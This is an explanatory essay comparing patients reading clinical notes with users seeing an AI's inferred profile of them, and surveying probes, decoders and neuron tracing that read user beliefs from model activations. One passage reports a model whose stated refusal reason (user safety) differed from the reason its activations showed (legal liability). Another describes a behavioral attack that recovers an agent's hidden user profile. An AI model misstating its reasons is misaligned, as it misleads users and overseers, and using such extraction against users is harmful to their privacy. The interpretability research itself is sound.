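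Unlike clinical notes, activations are not written for a reader, so displaying them through a probe will not by itself make them more tactful. Stored memory is easier to soften, because a developer could instruct the model to keep its notes about users inoffensive. The notes might then become vaguer while the model's answers stayed the same.

The biggest practical difference between a doctor's notes and a model's picture of a user may be timing. Patients read a note after the doctor has given advice, so a correction can only help next time. A language model forms its picture during the conversation, so a user who sees it could correct it before the next answer. But patients could also choose not to open a note, which may be one reason so few reported distress. A panel that stays on the screen throughout a conversation would show the picture even to users who would have chosen not to look.

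## What patients found wrong in their notes, and what was corrected

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, used the same 2017 survey as Walker and colleagues to measure how many patients found mistakes in their notes. The survey asked patients whether they had ever found anything in their notes that they thought was a mistake, apart from spelling and typing errors. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors, about one in five (21.1%) said they had, and another 13.1% weren't sure.

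Of the readers who found a mistake, 42.3% considered their worst one serious (32.4% somewhat serious and 9.9% very serious). About one in eleven of all readers therefore reported a serious mistake, including about one in fifty who reported a very serious one.

These figures cover every note a patient had ever read, so they overstate how often any single note looks wrong. Among people who had read only one note in the past year, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. This may be why patients report so many errors but still think well of their notes. *Most patients understand visit notes*, a summary from OpenNotes, the movement that grew out of the 2010 experiment, describes a study of more than 20,000 patients, who overwhelmingly found their notes accurate.

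Patients at two of the three sites could describe a serious mistake in their own words. Bell and colleagues sorted the 356 usable descriptions of very serious mistakes into 14 categories, nine of which are in the table. Some patients described more than one mistake.

| Kind of mistake | Share of descriptions | What one patient found |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | Lung cancer that the patient had never had |
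| Medical history | 23.9% | No hand pain, in the note of a pianist who had come about hand pain |
| Medications or allergies | 14.0% | An infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% | Two positive lymph nodes instead of three |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | Examinations that never took place |
| Social history | 6.7% | Social drinking, for someone six years sober |
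| Conversations that did not happen | 6.7% | A discussion of the risks of an injection |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | The records of someone with the same name |
| Left and right confused | 3.4% | The wrong eye for upcoming surgery |

Some of these mistakes had consequences. One note described a very early form of breast cancer as "disseminated cancer", and another physician sent the patient condolences. In the lymph node case, the doctor had read only the summary of the pathology report. The patient, who had also read the detailed version, pointed out the third node, and this changed the treatment plan.

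After adjusting for other factors, Bell and colleagues found that women were 1.8 times as likely as men to report a serious mistake. People in fair or poor health were 1.9 times as likely as healthier people to report one, which makes sense because their records are longer and contain more that can go wrong. Longer records don't as easily explain the differences by education. Among readers with a master's degree or doctorate, 25.6% had found a mistake of some kind, compared with 12% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Among people who worked in health care, 31% had found a mistake, compared with 19% of others.

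Doctors are unlikely to write more accurate notes about less educated patients, so these patients probably miss more of the errors. They also valued reading their notes the most. A system that relies on people to check their own records may leave the most errors in the records of the least educated.

### How many of the mistakes were real

Bell and colleagues measured errors as patients reported them. They did not check the reports against the records, and they acknowledge that some may be disagreements with the doctor rather than mistakes. Even checking would not settle every case, because a symptom that the doctor never wrote down would not appear in the record. They cite a study that avoided this problem by having trained actors pose as patients and making audio recordings of the visits. Some findings in the doctors' notes were based on things that had not happened.

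In a smaller pilot, clinicians did check what patients reported. For a year, notes from 41 doctors ended with a link to a nine-question feedback form. According to OpenNotes, 44% of patients read their notes, and about one in 12 of those readers used the form. Of those who gave feedback, 23% raised a possible safety concern, most often about medications, existing health problems or symptoms. Clinicians confirmed 64% of these as definite or possible concerns, and 57% of the cases led to a change in the record or the patient's care.

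In a poster on the pilot, OpenNotes (2017) compares the 260 patient reports with 123 that clinicians filed through their own system for reporting harm to outpatients. Patients filed 4.2 reports per 100 patients, in a group of 6,225, and clinicians filed 0.3 per 100, in a group of 41,000. Only 23% of the patients' reports, about 60, raised a safety concern. Counting only those lowers the patients' rate to about 1 per 100, which is still roughly three times the clinicians' rate.

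The pilot suggests that patients are mostly worth listening to. But "definite or possible" is a generous standard, and people who fill in a feedback form may be more careful than people who tick a box in a survey. *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* cites earlier work in which the records of about 95% of patients differed from the patients' own accounts. The accounts were about 90% accurate and the records about 80%. If those figures hold generally, letting patients overwrite their records would make the records more accurate overall, but would probably also replace some correct entries with wrong ones.

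Error rates vary considerably between surveys. In Sweden, Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (*Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care Patients*, 2023) found that 51% of people who had recently received mental health care had seen an error in their record, compared with 36% of other patients. The gap remained when they matched the two groups by age and gender. They suggest that mental health conditions are more subjective, which leaves more room for disagreement about what the record should contain.

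Both Swedish figures are well above the American one, probably in part because the survey reached people who read their records often. It appeared for three weeks as a notice inside the online record, and a third of the respondents without mental health care had opened their record more than 20 times in the past year. The country also seems to matter. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, which covers mental health patients in four countries, the share who had found errors ranged from 21% in Estonia to 51% in Sweden.

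### Why many errors stay in the record

Many patients who find a mistake tell nobody. Bärkås and colleagues asked people who had found an error or an omission what they did next. Among mental health patients and other patients combined, 42% did nothing, 24% told a health professional at the next visit, 19% phoned, and 15% did something else. Mental health patients considered the errors they found more important than other patients did, but were no more likely to act on them. In the United States, *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors*, which OpenNotes summarizes, similarly found that about half of the patients and families who saw a serious mistake reported it.

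One reason is that the Swedish system had no digital means of correcting the record. Bärkås and colleagues suspect that patients also fear being seen as a nuisance. Another study that OpenNotes summarizes found that adolescents and young adults noticed errors about as often as older adults but spoke up less, citing a lack of knowledge and a fear of conflict. *Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records and Information Practices in Mental Health Care Contexts* describes a study in which patients avoided discussing the record for fear of offending the clinician, while clinicians avoided it for fear that patients would challenge what they had written. Both groups thought it would help to talk before the clinician wrote anything down.

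Patients who reported errors did not always get them corrected. Some told Bell and colleagues that their doctors had fixed a mistake at once, but one had "repeatedly attempted to fix this" and found it still wrong. Another patient's note mentioned missed appointments that the clinic had actually canceled, and pointing this out changed nothing. A respondent in *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* asked a therapist to remove a note describing the respondent as disinterested and absent, but never got a reply.

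Satisfaction surveys give a more favorable impression. Bell, Mejilla and colleagues (2016), in *When doctors share visit notes with patients*, analyzed replies from 4,592 patients in the first OpenNotes study. They report that 331 had contacted their doctor's office about a note, 29% of these perceived an error, and 85% were satisfied with how the office resolved it.

Blease, Salmi and colleagues (2021) confuse these numbers in *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, where they write that 85% (231 of 331) of the patients who contacted their doctor about an error were satisfied. But 231 of 331 is 70%, and the 331 include everyone who got in touch about a note for any reason, only about 96 of whom perceived an error. If the 85% refers to those 96, as the original wording suggests, about 82 were satisfied. Either way, the figure describes a small group willing to contact the office. The 96 were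 about 2% of the patients surveyed, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone who saw a mistake complained.

### AI-drafted notes

A mistake in one note can spread to others because clinicians copy old text into new notes. AI scribes, which some doctors use to listen to a visit and draft the note for them to check, may now add to the problem. *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’*, an article on MDLinx, a news site for doctors, discusses a patient's plea on Reddit for doctors to read these drafts properly. The article warns that the next clinician may assume someone has already verified the note, so a symptom that began two months ago can appear to be years old. One health professional who responded avoids AI scribes because checking their drafts takes more work than writing the note.

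This evidence is anecdotal, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI drafts contain errors or how many of those errors patients catch. A trial could measure both fairly easily by inviting a random half of patients to check the draft before the doctor signs it. Patients should be good at spotting an invented symptom or a conversation that never took place, because they are usually the only witness besides the doctor.

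### The right to request an amendment

Rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) give American patients a formal right to request an amendment to their records, so they do not have to rely on a doctor's goodwill. Section 164.526 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) sets out the procedure.

1. The patient asks the provider to amend an entry. The right lasts for as long as the provider keeps the information, as Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules, shows.
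2. The provider has 60 days to act, according to D3Rx's *Amendment of PHI*, a guide for medical practices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can take up to 30 days more, once, if it gives the patient written reasons and a completion date.
3. If the provider agrees, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It does not have to delete the original entry.
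4. The provider may refuse if it did not create the entry, if the entry is accurate and complete, or if the entry lies outside the official record or the part that patients may inspect. It must explain the refusal in plain language and tell the patient how to disagree or complain.
5. The patient may then submit a written statement of disagreement, and the provider may reasonably limit its length. The provider may write a rebuttal but must give the patient a copy.
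6. The provider must attach or link the request, the refusal and the statement to the disputed entry, as the Code of Federal Regulations specifies. A patient who doesn't write a statement can still ask the provider to include the request and the refusal whenever it discloses the entry in future.

The provider decides whether its own entry is accurate. A patient who disagrees with the decision can complain but cannot overrule it, though the patient can always have a lasting record of the dispute placed beside the entry.

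Very few patients formally request a correction. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records* reviews a six-year study in which about two patients asked for a change for every 1,000 who asked to see their records. They made 818 requests, 38% of them about clinical notes. In the 2017 survey, the share of note readers who had found a mistake was about a hundred times as high. The two groups differ, but the gap is so wide that most corrections must happen informally, if at all.

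European systems have tried letting patients add their own words to their records without asking anyone to change the original. The European Commission's original proposal for a European Health Data Space included a right for people to add information to their own records, marked as theirs, according to *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access*. Swedish patients could already comment on their records, but the portal dropped the function in 2022 because of technical problems. Clinicians did not have to read the comments.

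### Whose account should stand

Blease, Salmi and colleagues argue that denying patients access to their notes wrongs them as knowers, apart from any errors that go uncorrected. They borrow the term epistemic injustice from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who divides it into two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little weight because of prejudice about a group they belong to. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack access to shared resources they need to make sense of their own experience.

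Clinicians have expected patients to be too confused or anxious to cope with their notes. Surveys of patients mostly contradict this, so Blease and colleagues consider it an unfair stereotype. They argue that when health systems keep notes closed because of it, patients lose an aid to understanding their illness and a chance to correct the record, and clinicians cannot learn from patients that a note is wrong.

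The claim about prejudice seems the weaker part of this argument. A doctor can overestimate how much a note will upset someone without disbelieving anything that person has said. The worry also has some basis, at least in psychiatry, since 38% of mental health patients in the Swedish survey had taken offense at something in their record. The claim about lost knowledge is more convincing, because the pianist knew something the doctor needed to know and could not have corrected the note without seeing it.

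Doctors can reply that much of a note is clinical judgment, which patients shouldn't be able to rewrite. If a doctor suspects heart disease, the suspicion should stay in the note even if the patient feels fine, because the next doctor may need to know about it. Blease and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their argument does not challenge the authority doctors earn through long training, and they acknowledge that some illnesses impair people's insight into their own condition. They also accept that clinicians should sometimes withhold notes, for example if a controlling partner might read them.

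But it is hard to tell facts from judgments by the type of entry. Diagnoses are clinical judgments, but they were the most common kind of very serious mistake, and many of these mistakes were factual. One patient read in their notes that they did not have BRCA1, a genetic mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer. The patient knew that they did, and the surprised provider corrected the note immediately. A therapist's account of a patient's feelings is an interpretation, or "someone else's attempt to understand", as one psychotherapy patient put it, but the patient may understand those feelings better.

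It may be better to decide who settles a particular entry by who has the evidence for it. A patient should usually be able to settle whether they drink, and a doctor whether a scan looks suspicious. Where both have some evidence, a statement of disagreement is a sensible compromise, because it adds the patient's view to the record without removing the doctor's. The patient who was six years sober made a similar suggestion to Bell and colleagues, which was that patients should write their own note about each appointment so that the two notes together would show what really happened.

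### From 1,000 readers to corrected notes

None of these studies follows errors from when a patient sees them to when the record is corrected, but their results can be combined into a rough estimate. Suppose 1,000 patients read their notes.

| Step | Rate | Patients left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a mistake | 21.1% of readers | 211 | Measured by Bell and colleagues in the United States |
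| Told staff at the next visit or by phone | 43% of those | 91 | Measured by Bärkås and colleagues in Sweden; assumed to apply to American patients |
| Got the record or their care changed | 57% of those | 52 | Measured in the OpenNotes pilot for possible safety concerns; assumed to apply to all mistakes |

On these assumptions, about a quarter of the patients who find a mistake get something changed. Of the other 159, 120 never tell staff in either of these ways, and 39 do but get nothing changed.

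The final number is uncertain. If everyone who "did something else" also reported the mistake, 70 patients would have their notes changed. If the 57% applies only to concerns that clinicians had confirmed, the number falls to about 33. In the first OpenNotes study, only about 21 in every 1,000 patients contacted the office about an error, which suggests an even lower number, although some may have waited for their next visit. Some reported mistakes also shouldn't lead to a change, because they are trivial or the doctor is right. The estimate leaves out errors that patients never notice.

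In the example, if every patient who found a mistake reported it, and clinicians acted on the same share of reports as before, 120 patients would get a change, 68 more than now. If clinicians acted on every report but no more patients came forward, 91 would get one, 39 more than now. There is therefore more to gain from making mistakes easier to report than from making clinicians more responsive. A hospital would need to do both to get changes for nearly all of the 211 patients who found a mistake.

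Some patients don't notice the errors in their notes, and some who do never get them corrected. A developer who shows users their user model has dealt only with the first problem. Requesting a correction should be easier than in a hospital, because an edit button beside each attribute spares the user an awkward conversation with the person who wrote it. But the correction may not take effect. A doctor who reads a corrected note sees the correction, whereas a model whose inference exists only in its activations may go on using it after the user has changed the label on the screen. To find out where corrections fail, a developer would have to count how many users notice a wrong attribute, how many try to change it, and how often the model's answers then change to match.

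## Reading the picture from inside the model

To find out whether a correction took effect, a developer has to know what the model believed about the user before and after it. Anyone building a tool to read that belief from activations must first decide whether a correct reading is one that matches who the user is or who the model takes the user to be.

A tool's accuracy about users can differ greatly from its accuracy about what the model believes. Suppose a model talks to 100 people and gets the gender of 60 of them right. A tool that read the model's beliefs perfectly would match the users' real gender in only 60 cases, so it would look mediocre when graded against the truth. A tool that named the real gender in 95 cases would look much better, but it would misreport the model's belief for at least 35 of the 40 people the model had misjudged, and those are the people with a mistake to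 correct.

A display for users should therefore show what the model has inferred about them, since they already know their own age and gender. People's real traits are the better target for measuring how much a stranger could learn about someone from their messages. Researchers have often trained their tools on real traits anyway, because surveys can collect those, while no record exists of what a model inferred. Researchers have to create that record by questioning the model or observing its behavior.

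### Finding out what the model believes

The quicker method is to give the model a multiple-choice test. Holmov and colleagues add a question to the end of a conversation, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", followed by lettered options. They then read the probability the model gives each letter as its next word, without waiting for it to write an answer. For a question about income, the probabilities might be 70% for middle, 20% for low and 10% for high. An open question could produce a refusal, a vague reply or an answer outside the list.

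The order of the options can affect which one a model picks, so the team rotates them until every value has appeared at every letter. It also varies the wording and averages the results. Each attribute gets at least four versions of the question, and more if it has more than four values. The 13 attributes in the study require 57 short questions per conversation.

The test measures what a model picks when someone asks. That may have little to do with its advice, as Gemini's income estimates and salary recommendations showed.

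Revealed belief avoids this problem because it comes from the model's answers to ordinary questions. To measure it, Choi and colleagues sample several answers to a question such as where to renew a driver's license, because the model may reply differently each time. Another language model then acts as a judge. It reads each answer and chooses the value that the answer assumes from a list that includes "none of the above". The judge does this several times with the list in different orders, and the revealed belief is the average of its probabilities:

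*p*(*a*) = (1 / *Nm*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(*a*)

Here *N* is the number of sampled answers, *m* is the number of orders, and *p*ᵢⱼ(*a*) is the probability the judge gives to value *a* for answer *i* with the options in order *j*. Suppose the model answers the license question twice. One answer names an office in Tokyo, and the judge gives Japan probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 with the options in two different orders. The other offers only general advice, and the judge gives Japan 0.30 and 0.10. The average is 2.20 / 4, so the revealed belief that the user lives in Japan is 55%.

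Models also make default assumptions about users when they have no information about them. Choi and colleagues found that their model assumes a user is American, so they count a belief only if it is stronger than the model's default. Across Holmov and colleagues' conversations, three small models represented the average user as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, but were confident only that this user meant no harm. A display should probably mark such defaults, because someone who sees "male" on the screen may otherwise wonder what they wrote to give that impression.

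The hardest part of measuring revealed belief is finding questions that draw out a belief without creating one. When Choi and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. But in Holmov and colleagues' study, a version of the same model represented the average user as male. Differences in the conversations the two teams used may explain part of the contrast, but how they asked probably matters too.

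Choi and colleagues ran into this problem with PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants also completed a survey about themselves. They found two usable prompts for gender in the smaller Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). One asks for a made-up Wikipedia biography box about the user, and the other asks for an obituary. They kept only conversations in which both prompts revealed the same gender. They found no usable prompts for age, region, employment or marital status, or for any attribute in the 70-billion-parameter version, because all the prompts they tried were heavily biased. On these real conversations, they could therefore check readings against revealed belief only for gender in the smaller model.

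### Linear probes

TalkTuner, the Harvard dashboard, reads the model's activations with a simple tool called a linear probe. Training a probe requires conversations with users whose attributes are known, but chat logs rarely include that information. So Chen and colleagues had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained the probes on the resulting conversations.

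At the end of each conversation, they added the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is". To continue the sentence, the model has to draw on whatever it has inferred about the user's age, so the activations at its last word are a good place to look. With *x* for these activations and *θ* for the probe's weights, the logistic function gives the probability:

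*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*θ*·*x*))

When an attribute has more than two values, researchers often train a separate probe for each one. Suppose the activations are 0.5, 2 and −1, and three probes read the user's income.

| Probe | Weights | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1, −1, 0.5 | 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −2 | 12% |
| Middle income | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 | 62% |
| High income | −1, 1, 0.5 | −0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 1 | 73% |

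The probabilities add up to 147% because each probe is a separate yes-or-no classifier. Dividing each by the total gives 8%, 42% and 50%. A designer could defend showing either 73% or 50% for high income, but a user would react differently to the two numbers, and only the rescaled set makes clear that middle income was a close second.

On conversations held back from training, TalkTuner's probes correctly identified the user's age group 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the wording of the conversations alone predicts these attributes about as well. A follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions for the same four attributes in the activations of several open chatbots.

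Probes need little computing power. One for TalkTuner's model has 5,120 weights, which an ordinary computer can fit, and running it adds almost no computation to a conversation. The added sentence takes slightly more, because the model has to process a separate version for each attribute. Most of the work is in producing the training conversations, and each new attribute needs a new set.

The labels in this training data are the attributes that the researchers assigned to each invented person, so the probes learned to recover those attributes, which may not match the view the model had formed. The added sentence could also prompt the model to make a guess that it would never have used in an ordinary answer.

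Viégas (2024) raised a related doubt in a lecture about the project. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy, but it may have detected only the association between the car and money, not a judgment about the user.

Probes can also fail when real users write differently from the people in the training data. Holmov and colleagues tested an extreme case by training probes on prompts that gave an explicit cue about the user and then an unrelated task. On new prompts of the same kind, the probes for Llama 3.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that gives every value of an attribute equal weight, but on natural conversations they scored 0.43. Scores collapsed in the same way for two other models. Llama 3.1 probes trained instead on the model's own beliefs in natural conversations scored 0.70 on conversations of that kind and 0.72 on the prompts with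 cues.

This comparison changes both the kind of text and the label. In the prompts with cues, the label is what the cue stated, while in the natural conversations it is what the model picked in a multiple-choice test. Some of the drop may therefore come from the switch between truth and the model's belief. TalkTuner's invented conversations are also closer to real chats than a prompt with a cue at the front. Even so, a developer who wants to use probes in a product should train them on real conversations, with the model's beliefs as labels.

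### A decoder that answers questions in words

A probe can report only the values on its list, so checking whether the model represents a user as vegetarian requires training another probe. In November 2025, Choi and colleagues at Transluce published an alternative, a decoder trained to answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

The decoder needs many examples of activations together with the belief they contain. Choi and colleagues produced these in a dataset they call SynthSys.

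1. They chose 80 attributes, each with between 3 and 20 values. For every value, they generated system prompts that reveal it and user questions whose answers depend on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.
2. They ran the model on these pairs and kept those in which its revealed belief matched the intended value and was stronger than its default. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs survived, or about a fifth. For the 70-billion-parameter version, about a quarter did.
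3. They saved the activations from the user's question only. With the activations from the system prompt, the decoder could have learned to copy the attribute from there.
4. Two stronger language models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, checked the surviving examples again and wrote questions and answers about the belief in each.
5. They trained a copy of the model on the results. The saved activations take the place of a row of question marks at the start of the copy's input, and a question in words follows. Training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the copy unchanged.

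Training was modest by the standards of the field, at 5,000 steps of 64 examples each. It ran on one H100, a data-center chip, for the smaller model and on eight for the larger. Filtering is probably the greater burden. With two sampled answers per pair and up to ten orders of the options for each answer, the smaller model alone would require asking the judge up to eight million questions. The filtering was worth doing, since decoders trained on unfiltered data were generally no better at reading beliefs, or were worse, and they often deteriorated as training went on.

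In PRISM conversations with real users, the smaller model's decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. If the sample had about as many men as women, neither method did much better than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases, and did better on this measure than a probe trained on users' real gender. A tool that reads beliefs rather than facts should show this pattern. But 73% is less impressive if the beliefs were lopsided. If the model took 70% of these users for women, a decoder that always answered "female" would score 70%. The figure also covers only conversations in which the Wikipedia and obituary prompts agreed, which leaves out users the model was undecided about.

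Asking the model directly often worked well for attributes other than gender, so a decoder isn't always worth the trouble. But asking worked much worse for gender in the larger model, where the decoder identified the user's actual gender in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for direct questions with a free answer and 6% with multiple choice. Given these low scores, the larger model presumably didn't answer male or female most of the time. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. That would also be a problem for the multiple-choice method of Holmov and colleagues, who tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

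A decoder can answer questions about attributes that were missing from its training. Choi and colleagues left out six, including gender, age group and marital status, and the decoder still usually did about as well as a direct question or better. It did worse on invented self-descriptions that revealed a person's country, religion or occupation, each of which had more than 60 possible values. Its advantage over probes is harder to judge because the decoder received activations from the whole message, whereas the probes, which need an input of fixed size, received them from only the last five tokens.

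Developers may not need a special dataset about users. A decoder the team trained on an older, smaller set of general questions about activations read the PRISM conversations about as well as the one trained on SynthSys, although it was worse for changing the model's beliefs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this approach to decoders meant to answer any question about another model's activations, and describes the earlier work on user beliefs as narrow. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), training one of these oracles took about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of the surrounding text.

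The main danger with a decoder is that its description can be fluent but wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two unsolved problems with such tools: whether what they learn carries over to new kinds of activations, and how to tell whether they explain what the activations contain or rely on shortcuts. A decoder can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. So if a decoder reports that the model has made no assumption about a user's religion, the model may still have made one that the decoder can't read.

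The tool that traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian is related to these decoders but needs no labels. One copy of the model describes activations in words, another tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions mention users' gender without anyone asking about it. This makes the method good for discovering attributes nobody thought to look for, but less suited to a product with a fixed panel, which needs an answer about every attribute every time.

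### Forcing the reading through a short list

A decoder's answers come without reasons, so a user who disagrees with one has nothing to examine. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an encoder that turns the activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder that has to answer from that list alone.

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in activation space. For every token in the user's message, it calculates how strongly each concept is present, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the others to zero. It does this before anyone asks a question, so it cannot pick concepts to suit a particular answer.

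Most of the training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. The model reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The encoder therefore learns to keep whatever helps predict what comes next. After training on 72 million tokens this way, the team froze the encoder and trained the decoder on SynthSys questions, leaving out gender and age.

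On those two attributes, the system did about as well as a decoder with access to all the activations, if the first stage of training covered at least 36 million tokens. The short list therefore lowers accuracy only slightly for user attributes, although it did reduce performance on some more complex tasks. The system did poorly when the team replaced the encoder with a ready-made dictionary of concepts.

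The list can reveal reasons that a model doesn't give. When Llama refused a harmful request, its response typically mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability, and liability-related concepts were active in the list. A user could learn more from this discrepancy than from a label alone.

Some lists are harder to read. A language model wrote each concept's description by looking at text in which the concept was active. In one SynthSys example, the model had been told that the user was a woman, and the relevant concepts included words like "her", "girl" and "she". In another, a man asked about hormonal imbalances, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These may well be how the model represents a male user, but a man with a different name who saw "Jeff" in an explanation would reasonably conclude that the display was broken.

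The list is also short only for a single token. A message of 20 tokens could activate up to 320 concepts, and someone would have to decide which to show. For now, the method seems more useful to an engineer checking a doubtful reading than to the person the reading is about.

### Tracing single neurons

A model may hold information that it never uses, so another approach starts from the answer and works backward to the parts of the model that produced it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces answers back to individual neurons, which are units inside each layer whose activation is a single number.

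The method scores each neuron's contribution to a particular output by multiplying the neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the activation rose slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. One with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.05, because the output hardly depends on it. The method temporarily treats the model's more complicated operations as simple multiplications so that it can get reliable gradients in a single pass. It then keeps the neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the output.

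To find neurons for an attribute, researchers need labeled examples. For each neuron, they calculate how often a random example with the attribute gets a higher score than a random example without it. A result of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish the two groups, while a result near 1 or 0 means it separates them almost perfectly.

Choi and colleagues used the same kind of tracing on invented users who hinted at their country, for instance by mentioning a daily bowl of kimchi stew. They grouped the users by the country the model placed them in and searched by hand for the most influential neurons, finding 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they strengthened these neurons, Llama became more likely to enter the matching country in a biography of the user. The decoder's readings shifted along with the model's answers, although it had not been trained on such changes.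 This is good evidence for the decoder, because its readings matched the results of a completely different method.

The main burden is human effort. In a test on state capitals, the tracing returned 257 neurons for a question about Dallas, and the researchers manually picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. Automatic descriptions can't yet replace this work. One neuron identified sums ending in 1 almost perfectly (a score of 0.999), but its description mentions only the word "and" before lists. There may also be attributes that no single neuron controls. The researchers found hundreds of neurons that carried information about the language of a prompt, but none that controlled the language of the answer by itself. Few users would get much from a display of neurons, but a developer could use such a display to confirm that an entry affects the answers before putting it on a panel.

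### Working from behavior alone

All these tools except the tests of belief require access to a model's activations. Someone without that access can still change the user's identity and compare the answers, as Zhong and colleagues did, but this doesn't reveal how a system represents one particular person.

In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed such a profile from the outside. They studied AI agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf and remember things about the user between tasks. In their scenario, the investigator is someone such as a collaborator or service provider, who can send the agent ordinary requests and see its replies and visible actions. They have no access to the user's account and may not ask what the agent remembers.

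The method treats every choice that a request left open as a clue. Suppose the investigator asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and it recommends vegetarian places. The investigator hypothesizes that the agent has a note or some other record that the user is vegetarian, and repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs. A second vegetarian suggestion is weak support, since something about the restaurant request might explain both. A better test is to give the agent a different task, such as arranging catering, again with no mention of diet. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu counts against it. The final profile contains only claims with enough support and no contradictions.

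By the team's measure, this recovered more than six times as much as the strongest of seven earlier attacks across four sets of tests. It also worked on three commercial memory services and on the OpenClaw agent. The older attacks mostly search for the original wording of stored notes and find little once a system has condensed them, so the ratio doesn't show how complete the profiles were. Defenses that altered individual responses left much of the information recoverable. Stricter controls that tracked earlier requests worked better but made the agent less useful to its owner.

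Li and colleagues present this as a privacy attack, but users could use it on their own assistants. It would be easier for them than for an outsider, because they can immediately recognize a wrong claim about themselves. The method works whether the information is stored in readable notes or in a form that only the system can use. But it finds only information that affects a visible choice, and only for the kinds of choice the investigator thought to test. Establishing one entry also takes several tasks, so the method suits an occasional audit better than a panel that updates during a conversation.

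It also weakens one argument a company might make for keeping user models hidden, which is that other people could see a displayed profile. If strangers can work out much of the profile from an agent's behavior, hiding it mainly keeps it from the user.

### Choosing a method

Probes trained on the model's beliefs in real conversations seem like the sensible starting point for a product with a small, fixed panel, because they are fast and give a number for every entry. A decoder is worth the extra resources if users should be able to ask about things that aren't on the panel. The company that runs a closed model could use any of these methods, but its users can use only those that need just the model's answers.

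| Method | What it needs | What it can show a user | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The probability of each answer letter; no training | How likely the model rates each value when asked | Anyone whose access includes those probabilities |
| Revealed belief | Several sampled answers, a judge model and unbiased test questions | The value that the answers assume, after the model has given them | Anyone who can continue the conversation with the model |
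| Linear probe | Activations and labeled conversations for each attribute | A live probability for each value on a fixed list | The model's owner, or anyone with an open model |
| Transluce's decoder | Activations, tens of thousands of filtered examples and one to eight data-center chips | Answers in words, including about attributes missing from its training | The model's owner, or a well-equipped team with an open model |
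| Predictive Concept Decoder | The same kind of examples, plus training on 72 million tokens of web text | An answer and the concepts behind it, some of them obscure | The model's owner, or a well-equipped team with an open model |
| Neuron tracing | Activations, gradients, labeled examples and sorting by hand | Little directly; it helps developers confirm that an entry affects answers | Specialists with access to the model's weights |
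| Reconstruction from behavior | A series of ordinary requests across different tasks | Claims about the user, each with the choices that support it | Users, auditors and outsiders who deal with the agent |

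## Checking that a reading shows what the model believes

Each of these tools gives an answer whether or not the model holds a matching belief. A gender probe, for example, returns a probability even when the user asks about printer drivers. That number may reflect what the model assumes about the user, the user's wording, or a quirk of the probe's training data. Developers can tell these apart with a few tests, most of which take little effort, but some well-known probes do badly on them.

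### What the words alone give away

A probe may succeed by detecting only a user's words, even if the model has drawn no conclusion from them, as Viégas suspected with the Rolls-Royce. The text-only floor is the score that a simple classifier reaches using only the wording of the same conversations. It shows how much of the probe's success the words alone could explain.

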